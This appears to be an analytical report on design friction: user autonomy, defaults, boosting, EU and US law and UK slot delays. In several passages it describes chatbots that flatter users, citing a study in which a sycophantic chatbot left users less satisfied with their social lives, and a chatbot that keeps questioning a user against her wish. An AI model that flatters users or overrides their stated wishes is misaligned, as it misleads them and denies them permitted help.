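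Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want agents to do much of the work while humans stay involved or keep the final say. That is a fair summary of the ratings, but when people who were open to using AI described in their own words how it should work, only 9% of the descriptions explicitly reserved a right to review, choose or override. People can also want to take part in a task without wanting the software to make it harder.

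Given a choice of chatbots, many people prefer one that is easy to talk to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who picked the one that challenged them valued its objective advice.

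The same researchers ran a three-week trial with another 1,364 people. Those who regularly talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The difference is small, but it suggests that the popular choice had a downside people couldn't see when they made it.

People's stated preferences can also be unreliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help with writing, yet urgency had almost no relation to when they chose it. The effort a task required predicted their choices best. If users asked for more friction in a survey, that would therefore be weak evidence that they would keep it switched on, especially since they seem to want to avoid effort most.

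People also want different things at different moments. Chen and Gero asked the participant who had found the questions-only chatbot frustrating to design a better one. That person still wanted questions while ideas were forming, but also wanted specific examples on request. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people about AI that refuses to do some of their creative writing. Whether they would reflect on a refusal or look for a way round it depended on the refusal's tone, the situation and the role they expected the AI to play. Nora may be objecting to being questioned at all, or only to questions that sound like a job interview.

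*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) criticizes developers for treating such cases as a choice between safety and autonomy. Overriding a user's stated wish erodes her trust and encourages her to find a workaround, while giving in without thought abandons a duty of care. The paper says the strategies in between remain largely undefined. Defenders of friction have proposed four such strategies.

### Friction that people choose for themselves

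The simplest answer is to slow only the people who ask for it, as users of the app one sec do. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes such tools as "commitment interfaces", which people use to enforce a goal because they don't trust their future selves to keep to it. Stricter tools generally cut screen time more, but Allcott and colleagues warn that people may abandon a tool if they can't relax its limits.

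By this standard the chatbot should stop questioning Nora at once, because she never asked it to start. The case would be harder if she had told it last Sunday, "If I ever try to quit something, question me, even if I tell you to stop." Her two instructions would then conflict. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he heard the Sirens and begged for release. Most people think the sailors were right to obey the first order. But Ulysses knew what he would hear, whereas Nora may have learned something on Wednesday that she couldn't have known on Sunday.

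The chatbot could respect both instructions fairly well by agreeing to drop the questions after a short delay, such as five minutes. This might work because, as Allcott and colleagues explain, a person who decides about a few minutes from now feels less of the present temptation, so her choice is likely to be closer to the one she would make in advance. The researchers are still analysing which of their delays worked best. Most phones' built-in limits lack this protection because users can lift them immediately.

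Friction that people choose for themselves reaches only those who know they need it. Participants without limits underestimated their future use by just 4%, so they mostly knew their habits. People who have come to believe something false with a chatbot's help may not know they need friction, in which case they won't ask for it.

### On by default, with an easy way out

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who proposed sludge audits, has long defended mild paternalism. In *Why Nudge?* (2014), he mostly defends nudges that help people reach their own goals, as a GPS does. He also argues, and Yeung accepts, that some default is unavoidable. By that reasoning, a chatbot that instantly writes Nora's resignation letter has influenced her too. This is correct, but the default could just as well be to write the letter immediately.

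In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Sunstein argues that people often want someone else to decide, because they are busy, lack expertise or don't enjoy the choice. He argues that forcing them to decide anyway, for their own good, is also paternalistic, which is an objection to much design friction. Reflective questions, for example, are paternalistic in this way when they make Nora deliberate over a letter she wanted to delegate. Sunstein's preferred compromise is to ask people whether they want to choose or take the default.

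In Nora's case, this would allow the chatbot to ask its questions once. When she objects, it writes the letter and remembers her answer. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) reaches a similar position by comparing a chatbot to a fiduciary, a professional with a duty to act in the client's interest. Its example is a user who wants tips on the best vape. Under the paper's proposal, the chatbot should act as an adviser who respects the user's autonomy, not as a moral authority.

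The angry Nora also gets her letter. Some will count this as a failure, but the letter has no effect until somebody sends it. If the chatbot can also send email, asking her one question before sending would interrupt her less than asking three before writing, and the question would come when a mistake becomes hard to reverse.

The answer depends on how easily people can opt out. Only 23% of Allcott and colleagues' participants said beforehand that they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, yet 89% of those with the tool set binding ones when a survey guided them through it. The guidance may have helped people do what they wanted, or they may have just gone along with it. Low opt-out rates therefore can't prove that people approve of a default. A reasonable test is whether people can opt out with one plain request, and whether that choice stays in effect.

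### Friction only where other people pay

Mill held that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others. WhatsApp's limits on forwarding fit this rule because WhatsApp introduced them to protect people whom a rumour might endanger, whatever the sender wanted. The limits are therefore not paternalistic, but they still have to work and prevent enough harm to justify the burden they impose.

Nora's resignation may inconvenience her colleagues, but they have no right to make her stay, so the chatbot should write the letter. If she asks it to include a threat or a colleague's medical history, it has reason to slow down or refuse, even if she is calm.

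A rule that permits friction when a choice harms others is hard to apply, because almost any choice affects somebody else. In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $67 on average for the participants to leave it. If being left out counts as harm, the rule permits friction on most of social life. If it doesn't, the rule doesn't cover the trap the study found, in which many people use a platform because others do, even though they would prefer that nobody used it.

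Ryan Calo, a law professor, also warns in *Code, Nudge, or Notice?* (2014) that governments may use friction as a substitute for law. A ban has to survive public debate and the courts, while an obstacle in software can discourage the same behaviour with far less attention. Calo thinks officials should generally prefer to help people do what they are trying to do, and that hindering them should require the safeguards of ordinary law. His concern applies most to friction that people can't switch off, which is the kind this report recommends.

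### Teaching instead of steering

In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff propose improving people's skills, which they call boosting. A boost gives people a skill they can use in different settings, or choose not to use, whereas a nudge changes the setting in which they make a choice.

A standard example is medical testing. Suppose 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm to 9% of healthy women. Many people, including doctors, think a woman who tests positive probably has cancer. A boost teaches them to count people instead of multiplying percentages. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and nine of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. Only nine of the 98 positive results, or about 9%, are real cancers. Someone who learns this method can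 apply it to the next test without help.

Boosts avoid most of the paternalism objection because they need the person's cooperation and let her choose the goal. In Nora's case, the chatbot would write the letter, and on some other day it might offer to teach her a method for making big decisions, such as writing down what would change her mind. She could then use that method with any chatbot or on her own.

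That doesn't help someone who is furious today and never took the lesson. Boosts also take time and motivation, which the people who need them most may lack, as Abadal said of students who don't want to talk to Socrates. They also can't free people from a collective trap. The parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment understood the risk after reading about it, but still offered the same money.

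### Where the disagreement remains

Under most accounts of autonomy, friction is acceptable if a person has asked for it and can end it after a short wait. Most also allow a visible default that she can switch off with one request, and an offer to teach her something. Friction that protects others needs a different justification because it may openly override her wishes. The friction hardest to justify on these accounts is a set of questions she didn't request, asked for her own benefit, with no way to stop them. Nora's original case is of this type if the chatbot ignores her.

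Philosophers still disagree about which of a person's wishes have authority. On the view associated with Harry Frankfurt, people are free when they act on desires that they want to be moved by, so Nora's settled wish to think before quitting might outrank her anger. Others see no reason why a plan she made on Sunday should bind her on Wednesday, when she knows more. *Situating Vulnerability* emphasizes how a preference was formed, which would sometimes give reason to distrust both wishes.

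They also disagree about whether people may give up the habit of deliberating. Frischmann and Benesch treat the capacity to think as part of a shared heritage that societies have built institutions to sustain. They endorse pluralism and deny that everyone must hold the same ideals, but on their view something is lost when millions of people stop exercising that capacity, even if each is content. A strict liberal would answer that each person may neglect her own capacity to think, just as she may neglect her piano playing. If Nora told her chatbot never to question her again about anything, the liberal would want it to obey permanently. Someone who shared Frischmann and Benesch's concern might want it to check with her again in a year.

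## Can the law require friction?

A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of adding friction before competitors do. It also lets a legislature vote on a question that philosophers haven't settled. But a law has to say exactly what companies must do, and laws in this area do three things. Some remove manipulative ease, which is design, such as autoplay, that keeps people going without a decision. Some remove sludge, such as a long cancellation process. Others add a delay or an interruption, such as a reminder to take a break.

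Legislators agree most easily on removing sludge, since few voters defend it. Adding delay is much harder. Europe's most ambitious rules are still proposals, and judges in the United States have blocked several state laws.

### The EU's proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It would cover any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the business is based. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the law enters into force.

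Article 10 would forbid businesses from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act, an EU law already in force, contains a very similar ban. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the older ban applies only to online platforms and excludes anything that existing consumer or data protection law covers. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface, from social networks to shoe shops.

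A general ban like this is slow to enforce because a regulator has to prove manipulation case by case. The proposal therefore adds a list of ten dark patterns that would always be illegal. They include false claims that stock is running low, pre-ticked extras, and pop-ups that nag people to reverse a decision (The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). The Commission could extend the list without going back to the legislature.

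The ban on nagging could also prohibit some well-meant friction. A shop that asked "Are you sure you want to leave?" three times would be nagging, but so might one that asked "Are you sure you want to buy?" three times, since it would also be pressing people to reverse a decision. Regulators would have to decide whether the repeated question serves the customer or the shop.

The subscription rules both remove and add friction. Customers could cancel online in a few clicks and would have a right to reach a human. But a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted, and a renewal would have to come with a reminder. Both additions interrupt a payment that would otherwise happen without anyone deciding to make it.

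### A switch for endless scrolling

Article 17 would require companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. The duty would apply if a company designed a feature to have this effect or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Consumer law normally protects people when they buy something, but a person who scrolls for three hours may not buy anything. The proposal would cover this case by treating the choice to keep using a service as a "transactional decision", the legal term for a choice that consumer law protects. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this as a clarification of how the older law had come to be read. They also describe Article 29, which would ban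 any conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules, including through interface design. A company could breach that article by putting the off switch six menus deep.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the switch leaves the work to users. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that wants such features off by default. EDRi argues in its position paper, *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), that design that removes the cues to stop should count as unfair unless the company can show otherwise.

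The Commission considered this alternative but, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, its impact assessment rejected switching the features off for everyone, partly because that might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. She replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing how to keep them there. She also cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer EU consultations are not a representative sample of the public.

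A rough calculation shows how much the default matters. In the Netflix experiment, turning autoplay off was associated with 21 minutes less viewing a day, and about half of the people who tried this planned to turn autoplay back on. If 5% of viewers used the new switch to turn autoplay off, average viewing would fall by about one minute a day. If autoplay were off by default and half of viewers turned it on, average viewing would fall by about ten minutes.

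The Commission can draw part of its answer from the same figures, because half of the viewers would have to undo a setting they didn't want. That is a small burden, though, if undoing it takes one click. The worry about business models is more serious, since a company could have shown advertisements in those ten minutes, but income from unwanted viewing is a weak reason to protect that viewing.

Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that if companies build awkward switches, people's irritation will become an argument for weakening the law, as it did with cookie banners. She wants the final text to make clear that an off switch is no defence for a feature manipulative enough to be banned under Article 10.

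The law doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure its effect. The impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. This forecast covers all the measures together, so it doesn't show how many people would use the switch.

### Agents that buy things

The proposal would also give consumers clearer rights when AI agents buy products for them, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (2026). A year earlier, MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reported that the legal scholar Christoph Busch had called for explicit rules. He warned that without them, the reform might leave consumers vulnerable and businesses that build agents unsure of the law. Sibony and colleagues still consider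 it an open question whether the proposal protects people well enough in such purchases.

Laws about interfaces are hard to apply to AI agents. A rule that makes a shop show the full price for five seconds protects a person who is looking at the screen, but an agent reads the page in milliseconds, and its owner may not be looking. To protect the owner, the law would have to put the pause between her and the agent, for example by requiring her approval for purchases above a certain sum. People who get too many such requests approve them without reading, so the sum would have to be high enough to keep requests rare.

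### Who could impose fines

A companion proposal on enforcement would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handling such cases could also impose fines, and each country would have to set its maximum at at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if that turnover is unknown. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's enforcement role is the main reason for choosing a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

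Consumers themselves can currently do little. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the Digital Services Act, complains that neither the Act's rules on systemic risk nor its ban on dark patterns gives people concrete rights they can use against a platform.

### One hour a day for younger teenagers

Two months earlier, on 17 September 2026, the Commission had proposed a stricter law for children, the EU KIDS Act. It would bar social media platforms from offering accounts to children under 13. Thirteen- and 14-year-olds could use "mini accounts" created by a parent, and the platform would have to limit their contacts and cap their use at an hour a day (Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). From 15, they could open their own accounts. The law would also switch off AI chatbots for minors and allow fines of up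 to 6% (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*).

This too is only a proposal, and the Parliament and the member states must agree to it. If it passes, a 13-year-old couldn't dismiss the cap the way she can dismiss TikTok's one-hour prompt, so the cap would surely reduce time on her account more than the prompt does. But she might switch to an older sister's phone. The cap also leaves her nothing to decide, so it protects her time more than her autonomy.

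The two proposals overlap with each other and with existing law. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that since 2024, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act has required all but the smallest companies to keep minors safe on platforms open to them. The Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. But Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties.

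### The case against TikTok's design

The Commission hasn't waited for the new laws. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The article doesn't mention addictive design, but one of the Act's recitals (the passages that guide its interpretation) says that such harm may come from interfaces that stimulate "behavioural addictions", as the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) explains.

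On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act by failing to assess and reduce the risks from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (Verfassungsblog (2026)). *Beyond transparency the DSA takes on addictive design* calls this the first time the EU had treated addictive design as a violation in its own right.

The Commission also criticised TikTok's existing screen-time tools, saying that users could easily dismiss them and that they introduced too little friction. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender system. EU law may therefore already require the largest platforms to add friction, though only as one way to reduce a risk.

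TikTok can respond to the preliminary finding or offer changes, and the Commission can impose a fine only with a final decision. Meanwhile, pressure on the whole industry has continued. In July the South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) reported an EU demand for a separate mode for young users, aimed at the same four features.

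### Is a speed bump a limit on speech?

Unlike the Commission, American legislators are bound by the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from government interference. This is an obstacle to requiring friction in feeds, because feeds are full of speech. Frischmann and Benesch argue that friction requirements can survive a First Amendment challenge under the doctrine that concerns the "time, place and manner" of speech.

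American courts let a city decide when, where and how loudly people speak, as long as the city doesn't care what they say. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made performers at a bandshell in Central Park use New York's own sound equipment and technician. Courts apply "intermediate scrutiny" to such rules, and a rule must meet these conditions:

- It is neutral about the content of the speech.
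- It serves a significant public interest and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to. It needn't be the gentlest rule possible.
- It leaves people plenty of other ways to communicate.

A law that singles out speech by its content faces "strict scrutiny." The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass this test.

A law that made every platform wait three seconds before publishing a reshared post would treat a lie about an election the same way as a soup recipe, and people could still say anything to anyone. By Frischmann and Benesch's argument, such a law resembles the volume limit at the bandshell. A law that imposed the wait only on false posts would be different, because officials would have to judge what was true.

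Their argument is weak in two places. The doctrine developed around public streets and parks, but a feed is private property, and the company that owns it may want to speak through it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts under its own content standards as expression. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. A feed may therefore be easier to regulate the more it follows users' clicks rather than the company's own standards.

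The other weak point is evidence. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it. A state that required only a three-second wait would have only weak evidence, such as the small effect of the extra click that Guriev and colleagues tested.

### How state laws have fared in court

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought most of the recent cases. These cases concern laws about minors, which should help the states because courts accept protecting children as an important interest.

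| State law | What it required for minors | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (2024) | No autoplay, endless scrolling or push notifications | Blocked it, September 2024 |
| California, SB 976 | A parent's consent for personalised feeds | Let it stand for now, September 2025 |
| California, SB 976 | Counts of "likes" hidden by default | Blocked it, September 2025 |
| Colorado | Pop-up notices about health after an hour's use or late at night | Blocked it, November 2025 |
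| Virginia | One hour a day on each platform for under-16s, unless a parent changed the limit | Blocked it, February 2026 |

All of these were preliminary rulings, in which a judge decides whether a law may operate while the lawsuit continues.

Utah's law came closest to restoring friction in a feed. Switching off endless scrolling is content-neutral because the page stops no matter what it shows. But the law had to define which websites it covered, and it chose those where users interact socially. The judge held that this singled out social speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law.

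If legislators regulate endless scrolling only on social media, a court may find that the law singles out speech by its content. If they regulate it on every site, including newspapers and shops, the law is more neutral but burdens far more speech, most of it unrelated to the harm that worried them. Virginia's one-hour limit ran into this kind of problem because it would have cut off a long lecture on a video platform but not the same lecture on a streaming service.

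California did better, but for a different reason from the one Frischmann and Benesch give. The federal appeals court for the western states held that whether a personalised feed expresses anything depends on how its algorithm works, and that a trade association couldn't argue this for all its members at once. Individual companies can still try to show that their own feeds are speech. The court blocked the rule on "likes" because the rule hid particular information, and the court thought the state could have protected children in less restrictive ways.

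Colorado's law required platforms to interrupt young users and tell them about social media's effects on their health. The judge held that the state was probably forcing companies to deliver its opinion. A pause without a message would avoid that objection. But the experiments on one sec and on false news suggest that a pause works better when it comes with an option to back out or a useful warning, so the legally safest friction may also be the least effective.

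None of these cases involved a short, silent delay that applies to everyone, which is the closest thing to a speed bump. The argument for such a delay is still reasonable, and no court has ruled on it. Judges blocked most of the laws early, so the laws have also produced no evidence about how minors respond.

### What juries have done

Lawsuits over harm are another route. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services, in the first case of its kind to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a young woman, said the services had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for the larger share. Both companies said they would appeal.

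A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a lawsuit by the state. That case is less relevant to friction because it was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about children's safety.

Six million dollars is little to companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims are pending. If juries keep reaching such verdicts, features like endless scrolling become expensive, and a company may add breaks to protect itself. However, a jury that finds a design negligent doesn't say which design would have been safe, so the company chooses the friction and has an incentive to pick whatever looks good in court.

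### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

Laws against sludge raise fewer constitutional problems, because requiring an easy exit restricts speech very little. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, accused Amazon of making customers go through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel their Prime subscriptions. People inside the company called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and agreed to make cancelling easier.

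The FTC brought that case under a 2010 law that requires a simple way to stop recurring charges for things bought online. It had also written a broader "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make canceling as easy as signing up. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the rule a few days before its main parts were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. The 2010 law still applies, but the United States has no detailed national rule. Some states, including California, have filled part of the gap with their own rules.

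### A break after three hours

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is the clearest American example of a law that requires an interruption. It covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. It leaves out customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants.

If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notice reminds the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

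Three hours is long enough that a teenager who talks to an AI companion for 50 minutes at a time before school, after school and in bed, two and a half hours in all, may never see a notice. The duty also depends on the operator knowing the user's age, so a child who claims to be 20 may get no reminder.

No published evidence shows that the notices change how long people talk. TikTok's one-hour prompt barely reduced use, which suggests the notices may not do much either. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters such as how often they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't require them to count how many people took a break, so California may know no more about that in 2028 than it does now.

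New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025, and covers users of all ages. At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, users must get a notice that they aren't talking to a human. The law doesn't require a suggestion to stop. Courts treat a requirement to state a plain fact about a product more leniently than a requirement to give advice, so this law is easier to defend, but it has less to do with friction.

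California has also passed a law that requires a delay. AB 56, written to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires social media platforms to show minors a health warning when they first open the app each day. The warning stays for ten seconds unless the user dismisses it. After three hours of use in a day, and once for every further hour, it returns for 30 seconds and can't be dismissed. A teenager who spends five hours on an app would wait 90 seconds, plus up to ten at the start, which is only about half of one percent of her time. The warning also carries a message from the state about health, which is why Colorado's notices failed.

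### Slower slot machines

Since 31 October 2021, Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, has required online slots to wait at least 2.5 seconds from the start of one game to the start of the next. The rule applies to every adult who plays on a licensed site. At the same time, the regulator banned autoplay and features that let players speed up a game, as well as sounds or pictures that celebrate a "win" smaller than the stake.

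The delay directly limits how fast people can lose money. Since April 2025, players aged 25 or over have been allowed to stake at most £5 a game on online slots. If a slot keeps 5% of stakes, somebody playing at that limit as fast as possible loses an average of 25p a game.

| Shortest time per game | Games in an hour | Total staked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,600 | £18,000 | £900 |
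| 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | £7,200 | £360 |
| 5 seconds | 720 | £3,600 | £180 |

The Gambling Commission later assessed the changes and reported that play had become less intense and that it had found no unintended harm, so it placed similar limits on most other online casino games. Since January 2025, these games have had to last at least five seconds and cannot offer autoplay.

These findings are encouraging but limited. The regulator made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the 2.5-second delay contributed. Every licensed site changed on the same day, which left no comparison group. Less intense play also doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a person can still lose their rent money over a longer session or move to an unlicensed site that has no delay.

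The rule has advantages that a law on feeds would lack. A regulator can time a slot game with a stopwatch and take away the licence of a company that cheats. The rule slows every licensed competitor equally, and players have no good use for the extra speed. It also doesn't depend on players stopping to think, because someone who just watches the reels for the full 2.5 seconds still loses less in an hour.
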